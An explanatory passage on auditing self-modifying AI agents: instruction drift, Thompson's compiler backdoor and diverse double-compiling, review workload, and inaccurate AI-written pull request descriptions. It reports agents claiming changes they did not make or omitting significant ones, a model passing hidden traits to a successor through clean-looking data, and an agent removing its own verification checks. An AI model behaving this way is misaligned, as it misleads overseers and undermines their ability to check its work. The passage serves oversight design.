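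Ding and colleagues compare several systems that address part of the problem. One selects past experiences that resemble the current task, but doesn't establish that the lessons drawn from them are correct. Another stores links between notes so a reader can trace a conclusion, but doesn't keep bad notes out. A third stores routines in readable form, but these can still be out of date. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its modifications on a benchmark, but doesn't retest each one as later tasks change. Ding and colleagues found no system that combines all four safeguards, and no procedure for rechecking each stored lesson under the conditions in which an agent reuses it.

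Drift can also come from changes that are harmless one at a time. Suppose 100 accepted changes each add one sentence to an agent's instructions. There are

$$
\frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 4{,}950
$$

pairs of sentences that could conflict. The benchmark tests the full instructions each time, so it can detect a conflict that affects its own tasks. But if each sentence makes the agent slightly less willing to ask a user for clarification, and the benchmark has no users to ask, the agent could stop asking altogether without failing a test. The log would contain every step of the decline, and no single entry would look wrong.

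A company can reduce audit debt by recording the conditions under which each validation holds. For change 417, the entry might be "tested only with commands that read data". When the gate evaluates a tool that writes data, a program can find every change with that entry and test it again. This works only for conditions that someone thought to record. For the others, the company can regularly compare the current agent with a much older version on new kinds of task, and have people read examples of both agents' work. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent that can edit its own selection rules could remove the checks that made its earlier changes possible to verify.

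### Clean source code and altered programs

In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that reading a program's source code can't prove the program is safe. A *compiler* translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It is itself a program, and programmers often compile a new version with an old one.

Thompson described a compiler with a hidden trap that recognizes two programs. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds the trap again. The attacker can then delete the trap from the compiler's source code, and every later version will still contain it.

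A provenance log could be entirely correct and still not reveal a fault in the compiler. The log would contain the hashes of the clean source code, the compiler, and the resulting program, but everyone might have been using the faulty compiler for years, perhaps since before the log began.

David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005, known as diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, independent compiler. Write *c*(*s*) for the program that compiler *c* produces from source code *s*. If *A* is the suspect compiler, *s* is its source code and *T* is the independent compiler, the steps are:

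1. Compile the source with the independent compiler to get *B* = *T*(*s*).
2. Use the result to compile the same source again, which gives *B*(*s*).
3. Compile the source with the suspect compiler, which gives *A*(*s*).
4. Check that *B*(*s*) and *A*(*s*) are identical.

*A* and *B* may contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if both do what the source code specifies, they should give identical output when they compile the same program. If *A* adds a trap and *B* doesn't, the outputs will differ.

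The compiler has to produce the same output every time, and *T* must not contain the same trap. *T* can be slow or have unrelated faults, so a simple compiler from another team may be enough. A match shows that the compiled program corresponds to its source, but someone still has to check that the source is harmless. A company whose agents can edit its build tools could use this method to check the compiler that builds its gate and logging program.

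There is no direct equivalent for models. A model that writes training data for its successor is a little like Thompson's compiler, since it can pass on a trait through data that looks clean. But if an independent model wrote the data instead, the successor's weights would differ even if neither model had a hidden trait, so the company could compare only how the two successors behave.

### More changes than people can read

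Even if the log contained everything an investigator needed, people would have to read it. At 25,000 changes a day and five minutes each, that would take

$$
\frac{25{,}000 \times 5}{60} \approx 2{,}080 \text{ hours a day}.
$$

The company would need 260 people to do nothing else for eight hours a day. Five minutes is also short for a change like the retry rule, whose danger depends on which tools the agent has.

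Sampling makes the work manageable, since reading 1% of the changes takes about 21 hours of work a day, which three people could do. Like random replays of training steps, this would find common faults but would probably miss rare ones. If 25 of the day's 25,000 changes are seriously faulty, the chance of reading at least one of them is 22%. The company can sample riskier changes more often, but then it depends on the program that estimates the risk, which may miss the same faults as the gate.

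AI summaries could let people review more changes, but readers see only what the model includes. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests and flagged 406 (1.7%) as having descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. At 1.7%, a company with 25,000 changes a day would have about 425 misleading descriptions a day. This estimate is rough because the automatic method missed almost half of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample, and about a quarter of its warnings were wrong.

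The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that were at least partly inaccurate. The most common problem, found in 45.4% of them, was claiming a change that the agent hadn't made. In 22.0%, the description left out significant changes. Omissions are worse for someone who reads only summaries, because the text gives no sign that the diff needs a closer look.

A separate model could write the summaries, but it can make mistakes too. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives an example of an AI review comment that warned of a database vulnerability in a change that didn't touch any database code. A person can dismiss such a false alarm by reading the diff, but checking hundreds of them would use up the time the summaries are meant to save.

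A program can make summaries safer by checking that every changed file appears in the summary and that each claim points to specific lines. People can then compare a random sample of summaries with the full diffs to estimate how often the model leaves out something important.

Grouping changes can save more time without hiding as much. Suppose 20,000 of the 25,000 changes come from 200 programs that each make the same edit in 100 places. People could review each program once and read the other 5,000 changes individually. At five minutes per item, this would take about 433 hours a day, which is work for 54 people instead of 260. A program can verify that the grouped edits are identical, but the same edit may be harmless in 99 places and break something in the last.
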